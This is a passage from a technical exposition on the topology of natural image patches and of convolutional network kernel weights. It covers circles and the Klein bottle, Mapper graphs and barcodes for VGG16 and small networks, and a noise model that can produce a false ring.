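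Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 790,000 patches from laser scans, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a brightness. Unlike the patches from photographs, these form separate clusters, each around a pattern with only two values. A camera pixel that straddles an edge averages the two sides, so photographs contain every intermediate stage as an edge turns or shifts. A laser pixel usually records the distance to the nearest object it hits, so the intermediate stages are missing. Turow and Perea add that later work found continuous circles in laser patches of 5 x 5 and 7 x 7 pixels. The sensor and the patch size, as well as the scene, can therefore affect whether the patches form a circle or clusters.

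### One circle, then three

Turow and Perea describe the surface of ideal edges as an annulus, a flat ring. Changing an edge's angle moves its point around the ring, and shifting the edge away from the centre of the patch moves the point across the ring's width. Shrinking that width to zero leaves the primary circle, which consists of the edges that pass through the centre of the patch, one for each angle.

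Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, looked for such shapes in the same patches with density filtering and persistent homology. Ghrist, in *Barcodes*, surveys their results. With k = 300 and the densest 25% of patches, a random sample of 5,000 gave one long bar for loops, so b1 = 1, and the patches along the loop were edges at every angle. With k = 15 and the same 25%, there were five long bars. (Sheng (2026), in *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs*, gives the cut-off as 30% in both cases.)

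Inspecting the patches revealed that the five loops come from three intersecting circles. Two secondary circles each cross the primary circle twice but do not touch each other. The three circles therefore form one connected piece, whereas five separate circles would give b0 = 5. The secondary circles pass through patterns with three stripes, vertical on one and horizontal on the other.

Why do three circles have five loops? Count the pieces. There are four crossings, two on each secondary circle. They cut the primary circle into four arcs and each secondary circle into two, which makes eight arcs. It takes three arcs to connect four points without closing a loop, and each of the remaining five arcs closes one new loop. In general, for points joined by arcs,

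$$b_1=\text{arcs}-\text{points}+b_0=8-4+1=5 .$$

The change from one circle to three comes entirely from changing k. Vertical and horizontal lines apparently form dense but narrow bands, so they pass the filter at k = 15 but not at k = 300.

The preference for vertical and horizontal in the secondary circles mostly reflects a world full of upright and level things, rather than the pixel grid, which has the same two directions. Ghrist describes how researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with the camera held at 45 degrees. The secondary circles followed the true vertical and horizontal of the scene instead of the rows and columns of pixels.

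### A formula for edges and lines

Give the nine pixels coordinates x and y, each −1, 0 or 1, with x running to the right and y downwards. The edges of the primary circle are then

$$x\cos t+y\sin t ,$$

with t from 0 to 360 degrees. This is the family K(θ) from before, written pixel by pixel.

Strictly, this formula gives a steady ramp from dark to light, not a step. For vertical and horizontal edges through the centre, the ramp and the step both give −1, 0, 1 after the camera's averaging. For a diagonal edge, the averaged step has the same value in all three pixels on the light side, whereas the ramp is twice as bright in the corner as in the corner's two neighbours. These two diagonal patterns still have a correlation of 0.94, so the formula describes the circle well enough for most purposes.

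To include lines we need a second angle. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, write the full family as

$$F(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sin\theta_2\;u+\cos\theta_2\,(2u^2-1),\qquad u=x\cos\theta_1+y\sin\theta_1 .$$

The first angle sets the direction in which brightness changes. The second sets the mixture of an edge, u, and a line, 2u² − 1. With θ1 = 0, every column is uniform and we can list its values:

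| θ2 | Left, middle and right column | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, −1, 1 | dark line on a light ground |
| 45° | 0, −0.71, 1.41 | between a dark line and an edge |
| 90° | −1, 0, 1 | edge, dark to light (the slice K) |
| 180° | −1, 1, −1 | light line on a dark ground |
| 270° | 1, 0, −1 | edge, light to dark |

As θ2 goes through 360 degrees, the pattern changes from a dark line to an edge, then to a light line, then to the reversed edge, and back to the dark line. These patterns form the secondary circle of vertical stripes. The secondary circle of horizontal stripes has θ1 = 90 degrees, and the primary circle has θ2 = 90 degrees. Each secondary circle meets the primary circle at two edges that are negatives of each other.

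Two angles that vary independently normally describe a torus. Here, however, each patch has two pairs of angles. Turning θ1 by 180 degrees changes u to −u. This leaves 2u² − 1 as it was and reverses the edge term, but changing the sign of θ2 reverses the edge term a second time and does not affect its cosine. So

$$F(\theta_1+180^\circ,\,-\theta_2)=F(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

For instance, (0°, 45°) and (180°, −45°) both give the columns 0, −0.71 and 1.41 in the table. Sheng says that Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues proved there are no other coincidences in an almost identical family.

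We can therefore restrict θ1 to the range from 0 to 180 degrees and let θ2 go all the way round. These ranges form a rectangle whose opposite sides represent the same patches. The top matches the bottom directly, but the right side matches the left side upside down, because θ2 has changed sign. Gluing the matching sides together produces a Klein bottle, which is a closed surface like the torus but has only one side. It cannot exist in ordinary three-dimensional space without passing through itself, but it can in the eight-dimensional space of standardised patches.

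The three circles lie on the Klein bottle and cut it into four regions. The three-circle model leaves out the patches in these regions, which show tilted lines, light or dark, and blends of those lines with tilted edges. Telling the two models apart in real data therefore requires checking whether lines at every angle are common, or only vertical and horizontal ones.

### Klein bottle or torus?

The Betti numbers of a surface depend on the coefficients used to compute them. Homology adds up pieces of a shape, and each piece has a coefficient that records how often and in which direction it is used. With coefficients modulo 2, it only matters whether the coefficient is odd or even, so a piece used twice counts as zero, and so does a piece used once in each direction.

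Consider the rectangle again. Call the bottom side, walked from left to right, h, and the left side, walked upwards, v. To walk around the whole boundary, we go along the bottom, up the right side, back along the top and down the left side. On a torus the right side matches the left the right way up, and the trip adds up to

$$h+v-h-v=0 .$$

On the Klein bottle, going up the right side is the same as going *down* the left side, so the trip is

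$$h-v-h-v=-2v .$$

A sheet counts as enclosing a cavity if its boundary adds up to zero, and a loop counts as filled in if it is the boundary of a sheet. The boundary of the Klein bottle's sheet is −2v. Modulo 2, this is zero, so the Klein bottle has a cavity and two loops, h and v, like a torus. If the coefficients are fractions or integers modulo 3, −2v is not zero, so there is no cavity. We can also divide by −2, which makes v itself a boundary, so v counts as filled in, leaving only h.

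| Surface | b0, b1, b2 modulo 2 | b0, b1, b2 modulo 3 or with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Klein bottle | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

These numbers also fit the count for the three circles, which have five loops. Adding the four remaining regions of the Klein bottle one by one changes that count. Modulo 2, each of the first three regions removes a loop, leaving two, and the fourth closes the surface and creates the cavity. With fractional coefficients, the fourth region removes another loop instead, leaving one loop and no cavity.

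Ghrist calls coefficients modulo 2 the most natural ones for a computer. They work well for detecting a closed surface, but a barcode computed with them cannot distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle. Telling them apart requires a second barcode, computed from the same points with other coefficients. If the cavity and one of the loops disappear, the surface is a Klein bottle.

The three circles don't rule out a torus either, because a torus can also contain three circles that cross in the same way, if the primary one winds around twice. The patterns themselves are more helpful. A dark line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, whereas an edge comes back reversed. In the formula, a half turn must therefore keep θ2 = 0 fixed and swap 90 and 270 degrees, which changing the sign of θ2 does. On a torus, the half turn would have to shift θ2 by a fixed amount, and no shift keeps 0 fixed while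 moving 90 to 270.

This argument only applies once we know that the dense patches fill the surface, and the evidence for that is weaker than for the circles. Sheng reports a cavity, b2 = 1, with k = 100 and the densest 10% of patches. That cut-off is much stricter than the one that gave the circles, and this k lies between the other two. The circle, the three circles and the surface therefore do not come from loosening a single threshold. Ghrist says the bars for cavities change more with the settings than those for loops, and that the barcode suggests a Klein bottle when "suitably trimmed with Occam's razor".

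*A topological analysis of high-contrast patches in natural images* (2016) provides some independent support. It used different images and patches from 3 x 3 to 7 x 7 pixels, and at every size it found a subset with the topology of the Klein bottle. The largest such subset shrank as the patches grew.

Optical flow shows how hard it can be to confirm a surface. Researchers had proposed a torus for high-contrast flow patches, with a formula in which half a turn shifts the second angle by 180 degrees instead of reversing it. As Turow and Perea recount, that group's own computation could not distinguish the torus from a Klein bottle. When Turow and Perea computed barcodes directly from the dense patches, they found no significant range of scales with Betti numbers 1, 2, 1. Using other methods, they concluded that the dense patches fill a three-dimensional shape whose boundary is the torus. The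 formula was right for part of the data, but the patches it left out kept the torus from appearing in the barcode.

### Circles in first-layer weights

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson looked for the same shapes in the first layers of several groups of trained networks. All the slices are 3 x 3. The fourth and fifth rows cover the same 60 colour networks, filtered in two ways. The number of slices kept in each row can be calculated from the other columns.

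| Networks | Test accuracy | Slices | k | p | Slices kept | Shape in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on MNIST digits | 99.0% | 6,400 | 200 | 0.3 | 1,920 | primary circle |
| 100 on grey CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 77.0% | 6,400 | 200 | 0.5 | 3,200 | five clusters |
| 48 on grey CIFAR-10, one convolutional layer | 69.2% | 3,072 | none | none | 3,072 | five clusters, partly different |
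| 60 on colour CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 11,520 | 200 | 0.14 | about 1,613 | primary circle |
| the same 60 | 81.2% | 11,520 | 100 | 0.35 | 4,032 | three circles |
| 82 on colour CIFAR-10, without max-pooling | 71.8% | 11,808 | 200 | 0.32 | about 3,779 | two circles |
| VGG16 | not given | 192 | not given | not given | not given | none found |

The digit networks give the clearest result, a single loop, which depends little on the network's design. Networks with only one convolutional layer gave almost the same graph and barcode, and three other designs, one with 256 first-layer filters instead of 64, also had the circle. Because the digit images are grey, each slice is a whole filter, so the circle is an arrangement of complete feature detectors.

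The slices from the colour networks most resemble the photograph patches. Under the stricter filter, they form the primary circle, with a loop about as persistent as that of the digit networks. Under the looser filter, two weaker secondary circles also appear inside it, each crossing it twice and neither touching the other, as in the three-circle model. The patches changed similarly when k went from 300 to 15, but here k and p changed together, so we cannot tell which of the two brought out the secondary circles.

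Each filter contributes three slices, one each for red, green and blue. A filter that detects an edge in brightness probably has similar weights in all three, so its slices are three points close together. The 11,520 slices may therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent slices would. However, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson checked the three colours separately and found the primary circle in each, so similarity between a filter's slices cannot alone explain the circle.

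The slices of the 82 networks without max-pooling form a different shape, two circles that cross at two points. The formula for arcs and points gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 loops, which matches the barcode. The weaker circle is the primary circle. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson call the stronger one "a strange circle we have not seen before" and describe it as combining lines, edges and non-linear patterns, so it is not simply one of the secondary circles. Most of a first layer's dense slices can therefore lie around a loop that nobody had predicted from photographs.

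Max-pooling may keep first layers on the familiar circles, but any of the other differences between the 82 networks and the 60 colour networks could also have contributed. The 82 networks had one convolutional layer instead of two, 48 filters instead of 64, and less than a third as much training.

### First layers without a circle

The 100 grey CIFAR-10 networks are the hardest case to explain. They were trained on photographs and yielded as many slices as the digit networks, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson consider them well trained. Yet their first-layer slices form five clusters, with no significant primary circle. Slices from the 48 networks with a single convolutional layer also form five clusters, but these include horizontal and vertical lines, which the clusters from the 100 networks do not.

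Poor training does not convincingly explain why the 100 grey networks lack a primary circle, because the networks without max-pooling were less accurate and still had one. The grey networks also had one briefly, early in training. A shortage of slices is not a convincing explanation either, because each colour of the colour networks shows the circle with only 3,840 slices, compared with 6,400 grey ones. The filter may have contributed, since it kept half of the grey slices but only 30% of the digit ones, and looser filters let in more of the points that can fill a loop. But that would not explain why the slices gather in clusters.

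Clusters of filters may serve a network just as well as a circle. Because K(θ) is a weighted sum of K and K′, its response to an edge is the same weighted sum of their responses. ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so the first layer would also need the opposite filters, −K and −K′, to preserve the full response. The second layer can then combine the outputs of these four filters to detect edges at any angle. Four tight clusters would therefore carry the same information about edges as a complete circle, and a missing loop would not mean that the network is insensitive to diagonal edges. We can't tell from the clusters alone whether the grey networks work this way.

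VGG16 is the only large network in the table and the only one examined by itself. Sheng lists a primary circle for its first two layers, but this cannot be right for the first layer, where the original study found nothing because 192 slices were too few to show a shape.

A single small layer lacks the repetition across networks that lets the density filter separate common patterns from accidents. With 192 slices, most patterns have few close neighbours, and the k = 100 that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used for the later layers would cover more than half of the cloud. The number of slices is probably not the whole problem, because eight evenly spaced edges are enough for a long bar, so 192 clean samples from a circle would be ample. VGG16's first layer might contain a reasonably complete set of edges that these methods cannot separate from the rest.

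Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call their findings "quite consistent" with those for photograph patches, which is fair for the digit and colour networks but not for the grey ones. Love and colleagues go further and write that trained weights often arrive at the same Klein bottle patches. This is loosely true, because edges and upright lines all lie on the Klein bottle. But the richest known shape in any of these first layers is the three-circle model, which lacks the tilted lines that would fill in the surface.

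Every circle in the table also comes from pooling at least 60 small networks. Suppose 100 networks each learn four edges 90 degrees apart, starting from a random angle. The 400 pooled points would spread all the way around the circle and give a clear barcode, although each network has only four directions. A pooled circle shows which patterns a certain kind of network tends to learn, but not how any one network arranges them. On average, 19 of a digit network's 64 slices pass the filter, and those 19 could cover every angle or just a few.

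## What kernel weights show from the second layer to the thirteenth

Second layers have many more slices than first layers, so researchers can look for a circle in one network instead of a pool of networks. Each of the small networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 has 64 x 32 = 2,048 slices in its second layer, compared with 64 or 192 in its first. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found the primary circle in the second layer of a single small network, and in 11 of the 12 layers after the first in VGG16. Edge-like slices therefore stay common far beyond the layer that acts on pixels, though what they do there is much less clear.

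### Second layers of small networks

All the networks in this table have 64 filters in the first layer and 32 in the second. The number of slices kept follows from the other columns.

| Networks | Test accuracy | Slices | k | p | Slices kept | Shape in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on MNIST digits | 99.0% | 204,800 | 10 | 0.1 | 20,480 | very weak primary circle |
| 100 on grey CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 204,800 | 15 | 0.1 | 20,480 | loop in the barcode |
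| one on grey CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 2,048 | 75 | 0.37 | about 758 | primary circle and weaker structures |
| 60 on colour CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 204,800 | 15 | 0.1 | 20,480 | loop, about as well supported as in grey |

(The last row contains a slip somewhere, because 60 networks of this design have 122,880 second-layer slices. It takes 100 to reach 204,800.)

The digit networks have the clearest circle in the first layer and the weakest in the second. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson report that the second-layer Mapper graph for these networks contains patches roughly like those of the primary circle, but more diffusely arranged, and that the barcodes did not confirm a loop. The grey CIFAR-10 networks have five clusters in the first layer and a circle in the second. The colour networks have a circle in both. So a circle in one layer does not predict a circle in the next, even among networks of nearly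 the same design.

The pooled barcodes describe a small part of each layer. With p = 0.1, the filter keeps an average of 205 of each network's 2,048 slices, and the other nine-tenths could have any arrangement. In the single grey network, a looser filter kept 37% of the slices and still gave a ring of edges. This answers the worry that a circle might appear only when networks are pooled. However, the evidence for the single network is a Mapper graph, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson say they needed more networks to get clear barcodes.

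### Bullseyes and crossing lines

The second-layer graph for grey CIFAR-10 also contains a pattern that Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call a "bullseye", which the Klein bottle lacks. Every pattern on the Klein bottle consists of parallel stripes, since its formula depends on position only through u, the distance along one direction. A bullseye changes in every direction. VGG16 has bullseyes too, along with crossings of two lines. In idealised form, with average zero, the two patterns are

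$$B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&8&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1&-2\\1&4&1\\-2&1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

X is the sum of a light vertical line, with columns −1, 2, −1, and the same line turned on its side.

The points on the Klein bottle nearest to both patterns are the vertical and horizontal light lines. The bullseye has a correlation of 0.5 with each of these lines, so after standardising it lies at distance 1 from them. The crossing has a correlation of 0.71 with each and lies at distance 0.77. Neither could be mistaken for a noisy line or edge. The bullseye and the crossing also have a correlation of 0.71 with each other, because a round spot and a small cross look similar when drawn with only nine weights.

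The images beside a Mapper graph are averages, so a crossing in one of them may not appear in any individual slice. If a group contains equal numbers of vertical and horizontal light lines, its average is exactly X, up to scale, although no slice in the group has a crossing. An even mix of light lines at every angle also gives X. Determining whether VGG16 learned crossings would require looking at individual slices. A sharp bullseye is better evidence of something new, because no average of Klein bottle patterns has eight equal weights around a centre weight that differs from them.

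### VGG16 and VGG19

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson applied Mapper to each layer of VGG16 separately, with their usual resolution and gain. They used k = 100 for every layer and kept the densest 40% of slices in layer 2 and the densest 30% in the others.

| Layer of VGG16 | Slices kept | Dominant structure | Patches with no counterpart on the Klein bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,638 | primary circle | none listed |
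| 3 | about 2,458 | primary circle | none listed |
| 4 | about 4,915 | primary circle | none listed |
| 5 | about 9,830 | primary circle | yes |
| 6 | about 19,661 | primary circle | yes |
| 7 | about 19,661 | primary circle | none listed |
| 8 | about 39,322 | primary circle | yes |
| 9 and 10 (each) | about 78,643 | primary circle | none listed |
| 11 and 12 (each) | about 78,643 | primary circle | yes |
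| 13 | about 78,643 | a different circle | yes |

Ballester and colleagues summarise this in their survey as a circle that dominates every layer except layers 1 and 13. Layer 13 has a different dominant shape, and layer 1 has too few slices to show one.

Carlsson gave two other accounts of the same network, VGG16, with a different emphasis. In *Using Topological Data Analysis to Understand the Behavior of Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier article for a wider audience, Carlsson described layers 2 and 3 as clearly similar to the circle from the digit networks, with layer 4 adding lines from the secondary circles and the "higher levels" adding crossings and bullseyes. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson gave the same description and concluded that VGG16 shows "with precision" how higher layers encode higher levels of abstraction, as in the mammalian visual system.

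These accounts don't contradict the table. The lines in layer 4 belong to the Klein bottle, so they don't count as new patches, and a layer can contain bullseyes while edges still dominate it. But the table doesn't show the slices becoming steadily more complex with depth, as someone who read only the two earlier accounts would probably expect. Layers 5 and 6 have patches outside the Klein bottle, layer 7 has none listed, layer 8 has them again, and layers 9 and 10 do not.

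Nine weights are also too little evidence for the claim about abstraction. A bullseye at layer 11 is the same arrangement of numbers as a bullseye at layer 2, and no more abstract. If the filters of layer 11 respond to more abstract things, this is largely because of their input channels, and standardised slices contain no information about those. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson write more cautiously that the new patches "may reflect" things detected at higher levels of human vision.

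The different circle in layer 13 closely resembles the unexpected mixed circle from the first layer of the 82 small networks without max-pooling. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also found it as the dominant structure in layer 5 of VGG19, a related network with 16 convolutional layers, again with k = 100 and p = 0.3. Since the circle appears at the start of one kind of network, early in another and at the end of a third, it is very unlikely to be specific to deep layers.

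VGG16 and VGG19 are especially good to compare because their first seven convolutional layers have the same layout, with the same numbers of filters and the same max-pooling steps. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yet layer 5 is dominated by edges in one network and by the mixed circle in the other. Either the extra layers further up changed what layer 5 learned, or two training runs can end with different dominant shapes. We can't tell which, because the comparison uses only one pre-trained copy of each network. The list of layers in the table may therefore be partly an accident of one training run.

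The only evidence for VGG16 from layer 2 onwards, and for layer 5 of VGG19, comes from Mapper graphs. Neither paper gives a barcode for any of these layers.

### An edge where the input is no longer pixels

Suppose a slice in layer 13 has the weights of K and takes its input from a channel that responds to wheels. Neighbouring outputs of this channel are 16 pixels apart in the original image, so the slice gives a large number where there is a wheel on the right and none 32 pixels further left. Moving the slice around the primary circle changes the direction of this comparison, for example from left-right to up-down. The weights determine where the wheel has to be, but the slice responds to wheels because of the channel. A circle of edge slices in a deep layer is therefore mainly a circle of directions, and it would look the same whether the input channels responded to wheels, fur or nothing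 recognizable.

Training itself offers a fairly dull reason to expect edge-like slices at every depth, though nobody seems to have tested it on these networks. At each step of ordinary gradient descent, a slice W changes by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_q \delta_q P_q ,$$

where P_q is the 3 x 3 patch of the input channel at position q, δ_q measures how the error depends on the output there, and η sets the size of the step. The change is thus a weighted sum of patches from the channel. If neighbouring values in the channel are similar, a typical patch is close to a constant plus a gentle slope, and the slope is what remains after subtracting the average. Slices built up from such patches will tend to look like slopes too, and slopes at every angle form the primary circle.

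Neighbouring values in deep channels are probably similar because their inputs mostly overlap. In layer 12 of VGG16, each output depends on a square of 164 x 164 pixels, and the next output's square is shifted by 16 pixels, so the two overlap by about 90%. If this explanation is right, the edges in deep slices reflect the smoothness of the channels and have little to do with edges in photographs.

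Standardising can turn a nearly uniform slice into a full-strength edge, just as it can produce a bullseye. A slice with columns 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 becomes exactly the same point as K, but the two do very different things, as their responses to three patches show:

| Columns of the input patch | Response of K | Response of the slice 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 6.3 |
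| 1, 1, 0 | −3 | 5.7 |

K measures the difference between the two sides, while the other slice adds up everything in the neighbourhood, with slightly more weight on the right. This distinction matters more in deeper layers. The ReLU step makes all their inputs zero or positive, so a slice's average weight determines how much it adds or subtracts whenever a feature is present anywhere nearby. Standardising removes this average, so some of the "edges" in VGG16 could be slices that detect a feature anywhere in the neighbourhood and weight one side slightly more, though the published graphs don't show how many.

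### Circles that form and break up during training

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also followed the CIFAR-10 networks through the start of training. Each iteration updates the weights from a batch of about 125 images, so 400 iterations cover the 50,000 training images roughly once. At each checkpoint, they pooled the slices and drew a Mapper graph. They did not filter the first layer, but for the second they kept only the densest 50% with k = 15 in the grey networks and the densest 30% with k = 100 in the colour ones.

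There are three published accounts, and they give different times, in iterations, for what appear to be much the same graphs.

| Account | Networks | First-layer circle appears | First-layer circle breaks up | Second-layer circle appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson | CIFAR-10 | 400 to 500 | more complex by 1,000 | by 2,000 |
| Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson | CIFAR-10, grey | 200 | from about 900 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
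| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | CIFAR-10, grey | 400 | 500 | starts at 2,000 |
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | CIFAR-10, colour | 300 | 500, but returns at 1,500 | 1,000 |

The order of events is the same in every row, but the first-layer circle in the grey networks lasts about 100 or about 700 iterations, depending on the row. These durations probably differ because people judged the times by eye. Most of the graphs are "carpets", in which a circle is only a ring of fuller nodes. As the ring gradually fades, different readers will stop calling it a circle at different points.

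Descriptions of what replaces the circle also differ. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson see patches more like those of the secondary circles, while Carlsson's article mentions horizontal and vertical patches with a more complex pattern in the middle. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson describe four edges that look much the same at 200 and at 1,000 iterations. This suggests a less dramatic change in the grey networks, in which four directions are stable nearly from the start and the slices between them appear and disappear.

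Carlsson hypothesized that a circle appears in the second layer after the first layer loses its own because the second has "taken over" from the first, which has shifted to more complex patches. He left this to future research. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson say only that one could interpret the change as a kind of compensation. Neither account reports a test of the idea.

The colour networks don't fit well with the idea that the second layer fills in for the first. Their first-layer circle returns at 1,500 iterations, and after 100,000 iterations both layers have one. If the second layer had only been filling in, we might expect its circle to fade once the first layer recovered. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the second layer learns from the first layer's outputs, so its slices may not settle until those outputs change more slowly.

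An experiment could separate the two explanations by freezing the first layer at 400 iterations, while its circle is intact, and continuing to train the second. If the second layer compensates for the loss of the first layer's circle, its own circle should now be weaker or absent. If the second layer only settles late, its circle should still appear, perhaps sooner than before. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed the first layer of some digit networks to a perfect circle, but for a different purpose, and they reported accuracies, not the shape of the second layer.

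### A measured version of the training story

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, object to the original evidence on the grounds that someone read the barcodes by eye, at a checkpoint chosen afterwards. They repeat the analysis with a number in place of the eye. Divide the length of each loop's bar by the total length of all the loops' bars, call the results p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

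$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

This is the persistent entropy of the barcode. The eight clean edge slices give one bar, so H = 0. Adding the five outliers gives four bars of equal length, so H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy is low when a few bars make up nearly all the total length and high when the length is spread over many bars.

They call a barcode dispersed if at least m bars each make up a share c or more of the total length, and condensed if the longest k bars together make up more than 1 − c, with k smaller than m. This k is unrelated to density. With c = 0.2, m = 4 and k = 1, for example, a barcode of four equal bars is dispersed, and one with a single bar that makes up 85% of the length is condensed. They prove a minimum difference in entropy between the two states when the condensed barcodes have a limited number of bars. A program then searches for the values of c, m and k that best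 separate the checkpoints.

On MNIST, the first layer's barcode comes to be dominated by one loop within a few hundred iterations, which supports the claim that the first-layer circle forms very early in digit networks. On CIFAR-10, the same change comes more than ten times later, which disagrees with the 200 to 400 iterations in the older accounts. The entropy may respond to a lasting circle and miss the short-lived one in the Mapper graphs. The gap could also come from the two studies' different methods for deciding when a circle exists.

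The second layer, by contrast, disperses into several coexisting loops as training goes on. This is consistent with the digit networks, whose second-layer barcodes never confirmed a loop, but not with the compensation explanation, which requires the second layer to gradually organise into one clean circle.

Entropy depends only on each bar's share of the total length, so a barcode with a single very short bar has H = 0, just like one with a single long bar. Many short bars can also raise the entropy even when one bar is much longer than the rest. A barcode with one bar of length 1 and a hundred bars of length 0.01 has H of about 3.0, more than twice the value for four equal bars, although anyone looking at it would see one clear loop. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues recommend discarding bars below a threshold, which solves this problem but adds another setting. Low entropy also does not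 show whether the slices along the dominant loop are edges.

### A partial replication

The undergraduate thesis *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning* (Zhang, 2024) repeated parts of the original work with similar small networks. Zhang trained 100 networks on MNIST and filtered the first-layer slices with the original k = 200 and p = 0.3. After five passes through the training images, the Mapper graph had a circular shape with edges at every angle. After 20 passes, the graph was more diffuse, irregular slices had appeared in the middle, and a persistence computation on it did not indicate a loop. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson still found a strong circle after about 85 passes, so the two results differ on how long the circle lasts.

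For grey CIFAR-10, Zhang looked at the second layer, with k = 200 and a very strict p = 0.02, which keeps 4,096 of 204,800 slices. The slices were scattered after five passes. After 50, they formed a primary circle with two secondary circles inside it, a richer shape than Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson reported for any second layer. After 100 passes, the shape was gone. (Zhang mentions 50 networks, which would supply only half that many slices.)

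Zhang blames overfitting, in which networks begin to memorise their training images. Between 50 and 100 passes, accuracy on the training images rose from 66% to over 70%, while accuracy on the test images fell from 66% to 65%. That is a small change to explain the loss of a whole structure. The length of training cannot be the whole cause either, because Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's grey networks still had a second-layer loop after about 125 passes, and their colour networks had one after about 250. However, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson varied their images with random crops and flips, which usually delays overfitting, and Zhang describes no such step. Overfitting therefore remains possible, but differences in network design or the density filter could also explain the result.

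### Newer and larger networks

Nobody appears to have published a similar topological analysis of kernel slices in a newer kind of convolutional network. The 2026 work on persistent entropy uses small networks like those of 2018. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the closest thing to a broad check, but it does not use topology. It covers about 1.46 billion 3 x 3 slices from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks, including residual networks (ResNets), whose shortcuts let a signal skip layers, and compact designs such as MobileNet.

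They divided each slice by its largest weight, found the principal components of the whole collection, and compared the histograms of slices along each component. Slices from different depths differ only slightly, though the differences grow with the distance between layers. The last tenth of a network's depth stands out most, followed by the second-to-last tenth and the first. This agrees fairly well with VGG16, where the same circle dominates across many layers and the final layer is different. But the histograms treat one component at a time, so they cannot reveal a ring. Two independent coordinates could have the same histograms as a circle's, yet together they would fill a square.

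Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how varied the slices in each layer are. They computed the share of the variance explained by each of the layer's nine principal components, then took the base-10 entropy of these shares. The average entropy falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, which is like going from between five and six equally important patterns (10^0.75 ≈ 5.6) to about three (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Deep slices vary in fewer ways than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if slices grew more complex with depth. A layer dominated by edges would have low entropy, since all the edges of the primary circle are mixtures of two patterns, but so would some other kinds of layer.

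Training seems to produce this narrowing. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the slices began with bell-shaped histograms along every component. During training, the spread along the main components stayed about the same, while the spread along the minor ones shrank. Repeated runs with different random starts ended with almost identical histograms, although MobileNetV2 varied more. This gives some support for pooling slices from several runs, at least for small ResNets like this one.

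They found that, on average, 12% of a layer's slices have all nine weights near zero, and that in about a tenth of the layers more than half do. The share is largest, at about 14%, in the last fifth of a network. These nearly inactive slices could distort a repeat of the VGG16 analysis, because standardising would stretch them to full length. If enough of them had similar patterns, they could pass a density filter and form a shape of their own. An analysis of a modern network could remove them first and then redraw the graph. The slices needed for this are already public in Gavrikov and Keuper's database.

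## How to test whether a shape in the weights is real

The ring of edges in layers 2 to 12 of VGG16 could be real but less meaningful than it seems. Each of these layers has a published Mapper graph but no barcode. The density filter removed at least 60% of the slices before each graph was drawn, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report no comparison with random or untrained weights. A calculation with random numbers shows why these gaps matter.

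### Noise that forms a ring

Suppose a layer's slices are random numbers drawn from bell curves. Subtracting each slice's average leaves eight independent directions. Let the variance along K and K′, the vertical and horizontal edges, be four times the variance along each of the other six. We then standardise the slices and keep the densest 30%.

On the sphere, points are 4⁴ = 256 times as dense at an edge as at a bullseye, so the filter mostly keeps slices near the plane of K and K′. If it ranks the slices exactly by density, every slice it keeps projects to a point at least 0.81 from the centre of that plane, on a scale where the circle of perfect edges has radius 1. K and K′ are the first two principal components, which Mapper uses as lenses for VGG16. Mapper would therefore draw a ring with edges at every angle and nothing in the middle.

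A barcode would not expose the noise either. For a very large sample, the loop lasts until √3 times the radius of the empty centre. Both numbers depend on p, the fraction of slices kept:

| p | Radius of the empty centre | Scale at which the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | no loop |

These loops are long compared with those in real networks. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson, using k = 100 and p = 0.1, found that the longest first-layer loop had a bar of length 1.10 for networks trained on MNIST and 1.27 for networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The loop in the noise ends at 1.57 at the same p, so its bar would be as long as the MNIST one if it began at 0.47.

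The slices in this example crowd around a circle of edges. But the circle shows only that vertical and horizontal edges are the two strongest patterns and are about equally strong, which principal components show without any topology. The ring in VGG16 would mean more than this only if it were sharper than the ring produced by noise with the same variances.

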